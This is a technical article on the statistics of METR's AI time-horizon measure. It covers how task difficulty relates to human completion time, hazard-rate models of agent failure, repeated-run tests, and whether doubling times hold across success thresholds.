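If γ is small, a task that takes a person ten times as long has only slightly more critical steps, so the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For example, a person might spend 20 hours gathering information that the model receives in its instructions. METR's researchers suggest something similar for video, where questions about a one-minute film are about as long as questions about a sixty-minute one.

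A flat curve also makes doubling times nearly useless. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute assignments rose from about 60% to 70%. The same progress means that their horizon doubled every 2.7 months and grew more than 40-fold over the period. The curve is so flat that two more percentage points of success double the horizon. On METR's suite, by contrast, an agent that doubles its horizon raises its success rate on tasks at its old horizon from 50% to about 65%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report progress as changes in the success rate.

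### Why length and difficulty come apart

Some tasks take people a long time only because people are slow at them. On the podcast AXRP, David Rein of METR gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people once did by hand for a living. Someone in the 1940s who considered the cost of hiring people to do this might have expected it to be a very long time before machines could do it, but computers soon did it easily.

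Other tasks are quick, but only people who know how can do them. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, compares multiplying 67 by 34 with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for someone who can do it, but far fewer people can solve the equation. METR's human times do not reflect this difference in how many people can do a task, because they come from successful attempts by people with relevant expertise.

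Rein defends this choice. Models can answer science and olympiad questions that few people can, yet they fail at chores that require no special knowledge. METR wanted a scale that captured this weakness. Rein suspects that the number of actions a task requires comes closer to what matters, but METR's attempts to count actions have produced little.

Leaving out failures also makes tasks that depend on a single insight look too short. If one person in ten has the idea, within five minutes, the task counts as a five-minute task. In its study of other domains, METR corrected for leaving out failures where it knew how often people succeed. People complete 72% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, so METR divided the human times by 0.72, which makes them 39% longer.

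Longer tasks can also be harder for reasons other than their length. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming, success falls more steeply with human time than it does on METR's suite. METR's researchers suspect that LiveCodeBench's long problems are also harder in other ways. The relation between human time and success therefore depends partly on how benchmark designers make their long tasks. Success may fall slowly if they add more of the same work, but it will fall quickly if they also add harder ideas.

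Much real work is what METR calls "messy". The goal may be vague, the situation may change during the work, or there may be no way to check whether an answer is right. Kwa and colleagues scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by counting how many of 16 such features it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

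Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function when every test of a guess was costly. But messiness did not visibly slow progress. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner tasks.

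The researchers built the score from features they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time, so its link with failure partly reflects that choice. People also disagree about what is messy. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them and the instructions specify what to do.

Making a task messier can slow people down but make it easier for an AI, although the evidence here is a single HCAST task. In it, the agent searches folders for a fact in a particular report. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the instructions. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24. At the average slope on METR's suite, this increase should have lowered o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%, but the rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR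 report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the answer more often.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included messier tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Two tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for AI if only one is easy to train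 models on.

### Equal ratios and equal steps

Even where longer tasks are reliably harder, difficulty may not rise evenly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve whose shape they estimated from 26 AI agents' results.

They use an item response model, which infers the difficulty of each task and the ability of each agent together from the record of passes and failures. In their main model,

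log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ.

Here p is the probability of success, α is the agent's ability, θ is the AI difficulty of the task, and β is a slope that all agents share. Human time comes in through a second equation:

θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

The function f converts human time into the average difficulty of tasks of that length. The other two terms allow families of similar tasks, and individual tasks, to be easier or harder than average for their length. If f were a straight line and both of these terms were zero, this would be METR's model with a common slope for all agents.

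Nguyen and Fithian use a monotone spline for f. This is a smooth curve made of several polynomial pieces, and it can rise at different rates but never fall. They assume that longer tasks are on average at least as hard as shorter ones, and estimate from the data how much harder. METR had earlier fitted a separate spline for each agent, and these predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single curve for all agents, which gives them far more data to estimate it from.

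Repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and the model also accounts for this. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Six failures at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than failures at six different tasks, so the model gives them less weight.

A flexible curve can always fit known data more closely, even if it only follows noise, so Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group with a model fitted to the other four. Splitting a family across groups would make the test too easy, because fitting the model to one crossword task helps it predict another.

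They compared the predictions using four measures of error, each with three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 comparisons in all. Their baseline was METR's model with a common slope, which did better than METR's usual model on 11 of the 12. The item response model had lower estimated error than this baseline on all 12, as did a simpler model with the same kind of curve. Most of the improvement was for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the time of GPT-4. For most individual agents the gain is too small to be sure of, so the evidence for the curve comes mainly from the results for all agents together.

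The estimated curve is close to a straight line except for the nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a small gain in ability can lengthen an agent's horizon a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and that average difficulty rises by 0.3 between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 between 30 minutes and five hours. An agent with a horizon of 3 minutes then needs 0.3 more ability to reach a horizon of 30 minutes, which would raise its success rate on three-minute tasks from 50% to only 57%. It needs 2 more units to get from 30 minutes to five hours, which would raise its success rate on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88%. Both improvements multiply the horizon by ten and look equally large on METR's chart.

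Besides comparability (equal steps in difficulty for equal ratios of human time), such a chart needs what Nguyen and Fithian call predictiveness, which means that the time a task takes people predicts how difficult it will be for AI. Predictiveness would fail if human time were unrelated to difficulty, as video length nearly is. If difficulty rose reliably with human time, but three times as fast for long tasks as for short ones, only comparability would fail.

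To judge predictiveness, they compare the slope of their curve with that of a line on which human time would explain exactly half of the variation in difficulty. When both quantities are measured in standard deviations, that line's slope equals the correlation, 1/√2 or about 0.71. Human time passes this test over METR's suite as a whole. It predicts little for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, and because it predicts well at other lengths, comparability fails too.

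Part of the flat stretch may come from the human times. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of baseliners and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead differs between tasks for reasons that barely affect an agent, tasks that are equally hard for AI will have different human times, which would produce part of the flat stretch. In either case, a tenfold increase in the horizon across this range is weak evidence of a large improvement.

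### Horizon or ability?

The item response model gives each agent an ability α, often called Rasch ability after the statistician Georg Rasch, and a time horizon, which follows from α and the curve f. Where the curve is flat, a small difference in ability becomes a large difference in horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted both against METR's published horizons for the frontier agents. They first converted ability to minutes with the formula

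2^(u + vα),

choosing the constants u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost exact, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. Some agreement is unsurprising, since both sets of numbers come from largely the same passes and failures and the formula has two adjustable constants. But the horizons from their own model are visibly further from METR's, especially between 2 and 30 minutes.

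This is because METR's calculation uses an agent's results on tasks of every length. The flat stretch covers only part of the range, so a straight line is accurate enough to rank the agents and get the distances between their abilities nearly right. It is less accurate for finding the task length at which a particular agent succeeds half the time. For some agents with horizons of a few minutes, the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

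Nguyen and Fithian conclude that if the true relation is not a straight line, METR's numbers should not be called time horizons, though they may still be good measures of ability. On that reading, equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart are roughly equal steps in ability, but the minutes on its axis are partly just labels. The horizons from the new model are literal minutes, but a doubling is then a much smaller step in ability in some places than in others. Only if the relation is a straight line can the same number be a literal time and also represent a roughly equal step in ability each time it doubles.

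The exponential trend in METR's horizons by release date remains, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. In terms of ability, the trend is a rise of about the same amount each year. That rise can speed up or slow down, but it has no doubling time of its own because ability has no zero point. The constant v, which sets how many doublings correspond to one unit of ability, comes entirely from matching ability to METR's minutes.

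Their analysis assumes, among other things, that METR's tasks represent the work we care about and that one number per task is enough to describe its difficulty. It also covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours, and the nearly straight relation may not continue beyond that. If there were another flat stretch among tasks of several days or weeks, agents could cross it with little improvement, and their horizons would rise sharply. A model that assumes a straight line would not show that anything unusual had happened.

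## Do task lengths add up for an AI as they do for a clock?

Length is a ratio scale because when two rods are laid end to end, their lengths add. The time people take to do tasks adds in the same way. But a ratio of time horizons is informative about agents only if some feature of their performance also adds as the minutes do. In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple model that has such a feature.

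### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks what it could mean for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when the longer task might seem to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

We can answer this with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, which for an agent is the rate at which it fails per minute of human time, given that it has not yet failed. The simplest assumption is that the hazard is constant, so an agent that has got through an hour's worth of a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first.

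Suppose an agent gets through each minute's worth of work with probability q. It then gets through t minutes' worth with probability q^t. If h is the length at which this probability is one half, then q = 2^(−1/h), and the success rate on tasks of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula. The 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life, measured in human time.

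Now join a task of length a to one of length b, and require the agent to succeed at both:

S(a + b) = 2^(−(a + b)/h) = S(a) · S(b).

When an agent does one task after another, the task lengths add and the success rates multiply. If the agent's half-life is h, a task of length t halves its success rate t/h times, and these halvings add just as the lengths of rods do. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 12.5% for a three-hour task. Ord gives the example of an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work. Its chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work is only 25%, so it can't reliably do a two-day task by doing a one-day task twice.

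If this model were right, the joining rule would determine which power of the horizon measures ability, because the lengths of joined tasks add but their squares do not. METR's logistic curve does not determine this. Under the model, the hazard is also inversely proportional to the horizon h. It equals ln 2/h, so an agent with twice the horizon is half as likely to fail in each further minute of work.

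Ord's suggested mechanism is that a task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. It then makes no difference whether we count an hour's work as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks. Under this rule, small failure rates accumulate quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can cause another.

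### A prediction about the 80% horizon

The half-life model has one parameter per agent, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. For the 80% horizon, set 2^(−t/h) = 0.8 and solve for t:

t = h · log2(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322h.

Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be its 50% horizon divided by 3.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the estimates are. Ord also found that exponential curves fitted METR's data for six agents about as well as logistic curves did, with one fewer parameter. He called the evidence suggestive and recommended a formal statistical comparison.

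However, Kwa and colleagues found a factor of 4 to 6, so the AI models generally miss the half-life model's prediction on the same side. This is weaker evidence against the half-life model than it may seem, because the AI models' errors tend to go in the same direction and METR reads both horizons off a fitted logistic curve, whose shape affects the ratio. Still, the gap suggests that success falls more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts.

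The success rates of METR's human baseliners fell even more gradually. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The pattern could also come from combining people of different ability, and this explanation turned out to be more important.

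### The case for a falling hazard

The next step was to let the hazard change. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. When it falls, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

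In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, Ord puts Hamilton's estimates of k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. (A later summary of Hamilton's results by the statistician Ruiqi Zhao gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models.) Ord did not find the improved fit decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. But k was significantly below 1 for every model, and this persuaded Ord, who withdraws the constant-hazard hypothesis in the post.

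The table compares the three shapes for agents, or people, who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 2-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| k = 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 50% | 41% | 22% |

The Weibull curve also accounts for the 80% horizons. Under this curve, the 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/k) times as long as the 80% horizon, which is about 4 times for k = 0.8 and between 6 and 7 times for k = 0.6.

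If the hazard really falls as each task proceeds, task lengths do not add for an agent. With k = 0.6, if the first hour halves the success rate, the second reduces it by only about another 30%. The effect of an hour then depends on how much work came before it, whereas a metre of rod adds the same length wherever we attach it.

The choice of the Weibull curve is open to doubt, since METR's logistic curve fits METR's data about as well, or slightly better. The two curves differ greatly for very short tasks, where the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers 99% horizons very uncertain.

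### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

METR's success curve comes from many different tasks, not from one task lengthened from one hour to eight. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such a curve can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant throughout each task, but its half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones. Half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard.

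| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 3 hours | 59% | 2% | 31% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

A reader who treats the averages as the survival of a single kind of task will conclude that 45% of runs fail in the first hour. Of the runs still going at the start of each later hour, 29% seem to fail in the second, 21% in the third and 17% in the fourth. The hazard is constant on every task, but it appears to fall steeply because easy tasks make up a growing share of the remaining successes. After a few hours' worth of work, nearly all of those successes come from easy tasks, and the apparent hazard approaches the low hazard of those tasks.

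The average success rate in this example is 50% at about 72 minutes and 80% at about 18.5 minutes, so the 50% horizon is 3.9 times the 80% horizon. For each type of task on its own, the ratio is 3.1, as Ord predicted. A ratio of nearly four is therefore compatible with a constant hazard if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as METR's do.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades, and Ord described it in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao works it out exactly for METR's curve. If the slope β is 1 or less, the logistic curve can be written as a mixture of constant-hazard curves. More generally, in a standard model where tasks differ only in how much they multiply a common hazard, a curve with slope β is compatible with any within-task shape k of β or more. A slope of 0.8 could come from a slightly falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a steeply rising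 one (k = 2). The same holds for a Weibull fit, so Hamilton's 0.6 is a lower limit on the within-task shape and gives no reason to abandon the constant hazard.

### Running the same task twice

Zhao separates the two explanations using METR's repeated runs of each agent on the same task. The task's difficulty is the same in each run, so differences between tasks cannot explain how the outcomes of two runs are related.

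In the two-type example, the agent passes both of two runs at an easy one-hour task with probability 0.84², or 71%, and both runs at a hard one with probability 0.25², or 6%. The average is 38%, the same as its success rate for single runs at two-hour tasks. The two rates match because, with a constant hazard, two separate hours carry the same risk as two consecutive hours for every type of task, and therefore for any mixture of types.

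If the hazard rises within a task, the second of two consecutive hours is more dangerous than a fresh first hour, so two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at some length under two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching length is over two hours. In Zhao's model, the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length

2^(1/k) · t.

The multiplier is 2 for k = 1, about 1.4 for k = 2, and 4 for k = 0.5. The test thus compares doing a one-hour task twice with doing a two-hour task, the same distinction METR draws when it defines a long task. The two are equally hard only if the joining rule holds.

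Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs on the original 170 tasks (TH1.0) and the enlarged suite of 228 (TH1.1). In the analyses that count as formal evidence, no model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so they gave no evidence of a falling hazard. Many of the strongest models had intervals entirely below 1, which would mean a rising hazard, at least on average. The table shows how many of the models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1.

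| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on baseliners | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

Runs launched together may share a fault, such as a server problem, which would make their outcomes agree more often than the task alone would. This extra agreement would look like a rising hazard. The second row therefore uses runs started at different times, and in TH1.0 the result still holds.

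In TH1.1 the result depends on where the human times come from. Across all the models Zhao could analyse there, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with only the tasks timed by baseliners, and 0.98 with only the tasks whose times were estimated. The last value corresponds to an almost exactly constant hazard. The cause of these differences is unknown. Smaller sets of tasks also give wider intervals, so some of the zeros in the table reflect a lack of data.

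The estimates for single models are extreme enough to raise doubts about what they measure. For GPT-5 on TH1.0, 1/k was 0.27, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.48. At that value, GPT-5 is about as likely to pass a one-hour task in both of two runs as it is to pass a 72-minute task in one. The corresponding k is 3.7, and an agent with that k and a 90% chance of completing the first hour of a task would have only about a 25% chance of completing two hours. A more ordinary explanation is that GPT-5 can do some tasks and can't do others. Repeated runs of the same task would then nearly always agree, and 1/k would be close to zero, whether or not risk builds up during the work. Nguyen and Fithian found such agreement throughout METR's data.

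### What the data cannot verify

Zhao lists the assumptions behind these results and says that METR's data cannot verify any of them. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent of each other. Longer tasks must have the same spread of difficulty per minute as shorter ones, and METR's decisions to repeat or exclude runs must not depend on the runs' outcomes. The tests of direction also assume that METR's logistic curve is the right shape for the average success rate.

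The first assumption is especially hard to check. For the strongest models in TH1.0, the estimated extra correlation between runs in the same batch was 0.17, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.82. A correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the model, would alone bring the estimates back to a constant hazard. Zhao therefore relies on runs from different batches there, though even those may share faults that last for days. Random errors in the human times, by contrast, would typically make 1/k look too large, so correcting for them could strengthen the case for a rising hazard.

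Adding task lengths depends most on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that a task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Without the assumption, a k above 1 means only that a task's risk of failure grows faster than its human time. This could happen because the hazard rises during the work, or because longer tasks demand harder ideas from the first minute.

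### Experiments that change the length

Several experiments vary the length of one kind of task, although all use tasks much simpler than METR's. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as words came in one at a time. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns also declined.

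To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not, so this cause of a rising hazard may matter little for today's agents.

Reasoning models are also limited in how many times they can reliably repeat an operation. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on repeating one operation without tools, such as shifting each letter in a string to the next letter of the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster than exponentially as the number of operations grew. It stayed high for short strings, then collapsed at around 7 to 344 operations, depending on the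 model and task.

One agent can also have several hazards within the same task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored each step of a 400-step bookkeeping task done by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's error rate in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the longest gaps between repeats could occur only late in the task. Its error rate in handling the current record was about 0.4% per step, with no clear rise, and it never lost count of the records in 8,000 steps. A task's overall hazard therefore depends on how much of each kind of work it contains.

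Errors also cluster in more realistic work. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a software engineering agent gets the next step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. Part of this gap could be the mixing effect again, because hard tasks have more wrong steps throughout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises the same concern about observational studies of this kind.

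A success curve that looks exponential doesn't establish that the hazard is constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks of increasing length. An exponential curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 cases, but within the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

The closest thing to joining rods is an experiment by Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) in *APIFlow-Bench*. They built simulated web services and had 19 models do subtasks in them, such as renewing an expired login or collecting every page of a list, both singly and in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, multiplying the separate success rates correctly predicted the pass rate, about 84%. For chains of 20, it predicted 41%, but the models passed 74%. The 74% excludes two services whose 20-part chains no model passed.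 Including them lowers the pass rate to 61%.

Here joining subtasks made the work easier than the multiplication rule implies, the opposite of what Hou and colleagues found for repeated operations. The grading explains part of the difference, because the program checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that the result depends on, so an agent can pass a chain without doing every part of it. Wan and colleagues also think that an agent that completes the early subtasks in a service tends to complete the later ones.

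### The same task at several lengths

It is therefore neither established nor ruled out that task lengths add up in a way that would justify a ratio scale for the kind of work METR measures. The original argument against this was that k is below 1, but that argument fails because mixed tasks also produce a k below 1. However, the repeated runs don't support a constant hazard, and results in the controlled experiments depart from it in both directions.

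Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on longer and longer opening sections of one task. For example, METR could take an eight-hour project, define checkpoints that baseliners reach after one, two and four hours, and have an agent attempt each section many times from the beginning. If lengths add, an agent that reaches the first checkpoint in 80% of runs should reach the second in 64%, the third in 41% and the end in 17%. Researchers could also start the agent at the first checkpoint with correct work in place, or insert an error and see whether it recovers. These variations would show whether a rising hazard comes from earlier mistakes or from harder work later in the task.

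Even with a good result on one project, the experiment would still need many more projects and several generations of models. In the two-type example, lengths add within every task, yet the agent has two half-lives, and its 72-minute horizon equals neither. If a new model halves the hazard on both types of task, its horizon doubles to 144 minutes, and "twice the horizon" describes its improvement on every task. If it halves the hazard only on easy tasks, its horizon rises to about 91 minutes, and the ratio of the new horizon to the old depends on how many easy tasks the suite contains.

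If minutes of human time don't add up for an AI, another measure of task length might. Mertens and colleagues suggested that the number of critical steps in a task grows as a power γ of its human time. If each step carries the same independent risk of failure, the success curve is a Weibull curve with k = γ, and task lengths would add up when measured in steps rather than minutes. With γ = 0.6, an agent with twice the horizon could get through about 1.5 times as many critical steps with the same chance of success.

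## Does the doubling time survive a change of success threshold?

METR could have chosen a success threshold other than 50%. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful where people can easily check its work, but much work requires greater reliability. If horizons at 80% doubled at a different rate from horizons at 50%, the doubling time would depend on the chosen threshold as well as on the agents.

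Kwa and colleagues estimated an 80% horizon from each model's success curve and fitted a second trend line to these horizons. They were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%, a difference well within the margin of error. METR still calls the two trends very similar on its measurements page, and it expects the true horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend.

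A model's 50% and 80% horizons come from one fitted curve with two parameters, and much of the close agreement between their doubling times comes from that curve's equation. The agreement would be strong evidence if the two horizons had been measured separately.

### How one trend follows from the other

The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. In logarithms to base 2,

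log2(80% horizon) = log2(h) − 2/β.

On METR's chart, each model's 80% point therefore lies 2/β doublings below its 50% point. With β = 1 the distance is two doublings, a factor of 4. If every model has the same β, all the points move down by the same distance, and the trend line through them keeps its slope. The two doubling times are then identical whatever the data. (Ord's half-life model, in which the 80% horizon is always 3.1 times shorter, has the same consequence.)

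METR fits a separate β for each agent, which leaves room for the trends to differ. If both lines go through the same models, ordinary least squares gives

b80 = b50 − 2g,

where b80 and b50 are the doublings per year at the two thresholds, and g is the slope of a straight line through the values of 1/β by release date. The values of β can vary a lot from model to model without affecting the comparison, as long as 1/β does not tend to rise or fall over time.

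Doubling times of 207 and 204 days correspond to about 1.76 and 1.79 doublings per year, so g was about −0.013. Over the six years of the original study, 1/β fell by less than 0.1, from typical values between 1 and 1.3. The check could have failed, so it is evidence that the steepness of success curves changed little while horizons grew more than 3,000-fold, but it is not a second measurement of that growth.

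Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, acknowledged in a January 2026 METR note that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. A model that improves at tasks near its 20% horizon can get a lower 80% horizon, since the extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one and had included the 80% figure mainly as a robustness check.

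### When the slope drifts

Suppose the 50% horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months for two years, while β falls from 1 to 0.6. The table shows the results at four success thresholds, with each doubling time averaged over the two years.

| Success threshold | Horizon at the start | Horizon after two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours | 645 hours | 3.3 months |
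| 50% | 1 hour | 64 hours | 4 months |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 6.3 hours | 5.1 months |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 15 months |

All four doubling times describe the same agents. These agents have improved much more on long tasks than on short ones, and no single doubling time shows this difference.

METR's own figures since 2025 suggest a drift of about this size. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's results for GPT-5 and o3 at both thresholds. The table below adds three Claude models, and its last column gives the β implied by each model's two horizons.

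| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 0.6 |

From the first of these models to the last, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times. At face value, these counts imply that the 80% horizon has recently taken about 1.6 times as long to double.

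The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first three come from METR's original suite and the last two from the enlarged one, TH1.1. Also, only the Opus 4.6 figures come from after March 2026, when METR removed the penalty on steep slopes. The penalty made every curve flatter, which widened the ratios in the first four rows, so the contrast with Opus 4.6 would probably be larger without it. With TH1.1, METR published doubling times only for the 50% horizon, so there is no official 80% figure to compare with the 131-day doubling time since 2023.

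More seriously, the low β of Opus 4.6 may be a by-product of the fitting and not reflect how the model behaves on long and short tasks.

### Why a better record can lower a horizon

When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Comparing the curves shows why the two horizons moved in opposite directions.

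The published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6, at which Opus 4.6 should fail about 2% of one-minute tasks. The altered data give a slope of roughly 0.9, at which it should fail 0.3%. The model fails short tasks more often than the steeper curve predicts, and the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. Each failure on a one-minute task lowers the log-likelihood by about 5.8 points under the steeper curve and about 3.9 under the flatter one.

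So the fitted curve is the flatter one. The two curves cross at a task length of around five or six hours, where both predict a success rate of about 60%. The flatter curve is lower to the left of the crossing, where the 80% horizon lies, and higher to the right, where the 50% horizon lies. Occasional slips on easy tasks therefore shorten the 80% horizon and lengthen the 50% horizon.

For most models, failures on long tasks would constrain the right-hand side of the curve. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 passes many of its longest tasks, so little prevents the model's curve from flattening. METR found that the same alteration did not substantially reduce any other model's 50% horizon.

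### Other success curves

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tried several alternatives in the March 2026 METR note. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that an agent always has some chance of failing even a trivial task. Another replaces the logistic function with a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. Others minimize squared errors, which gives less weight to a few surprising failures, or fit the data without assuming a particular equation.

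For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The resulting 50% horizons mostly stay within METR's published intervals. The effect on the long-run doubling time is small. A 35% cut is 0.6 of a doubling, and Opus 4.6's horizon is about 7.7 doublings above the first GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, so the cut would lengthen the average doubling time between those two models by about 9%. The alternatives affect comparisons between thresholds over the past year or so much more, because a 100% increase in the latest 80% horizon is one doubling, which is large compared with the 2.2 doublings in the table.

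Barry also cross-validated the methods, leaving out one family of tasks at a time. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents did best on both measures of error, in line with the later comparison by Nguyen and Fithian. The more strongly the agents' slopes were pulled towards their average, the better the predictions became.

This weakens the original check considerably. The version of METR's model that predicts best gives every agent the same slope, so its 50% and 80% doubling times cannot differ. In that version, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 5.2, and every other model has the same ratio. The better predictions suggest that METR's data are too thin to estimate each agent's slope well, though they do not prove that all agents have the same slope. The apparent drift in β depends on those individual estimates.

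Errors in the human times may also explain part of the drift. If a task that METR lists at one hour takes people three, agents will fail it more often than tasks that do take an hour, and such errors flatten the success curve. Barry estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This reduced the ratio for Opus 4.6 from 10 to 6 under the ordinary logistic curve. Under three other curves, the adjusted ratios were between 5 and 5.5. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and it also raises the 80% horizons of earlier models, so some widening could remain. Still, 10 looks more like an extreme result of one method than a reliable estimate of the model's ratio.

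### Why a shared slope does not guarantee parallel trends

The algebra above also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the trends at the two success thresholds can differ even if all agents have the same slope.

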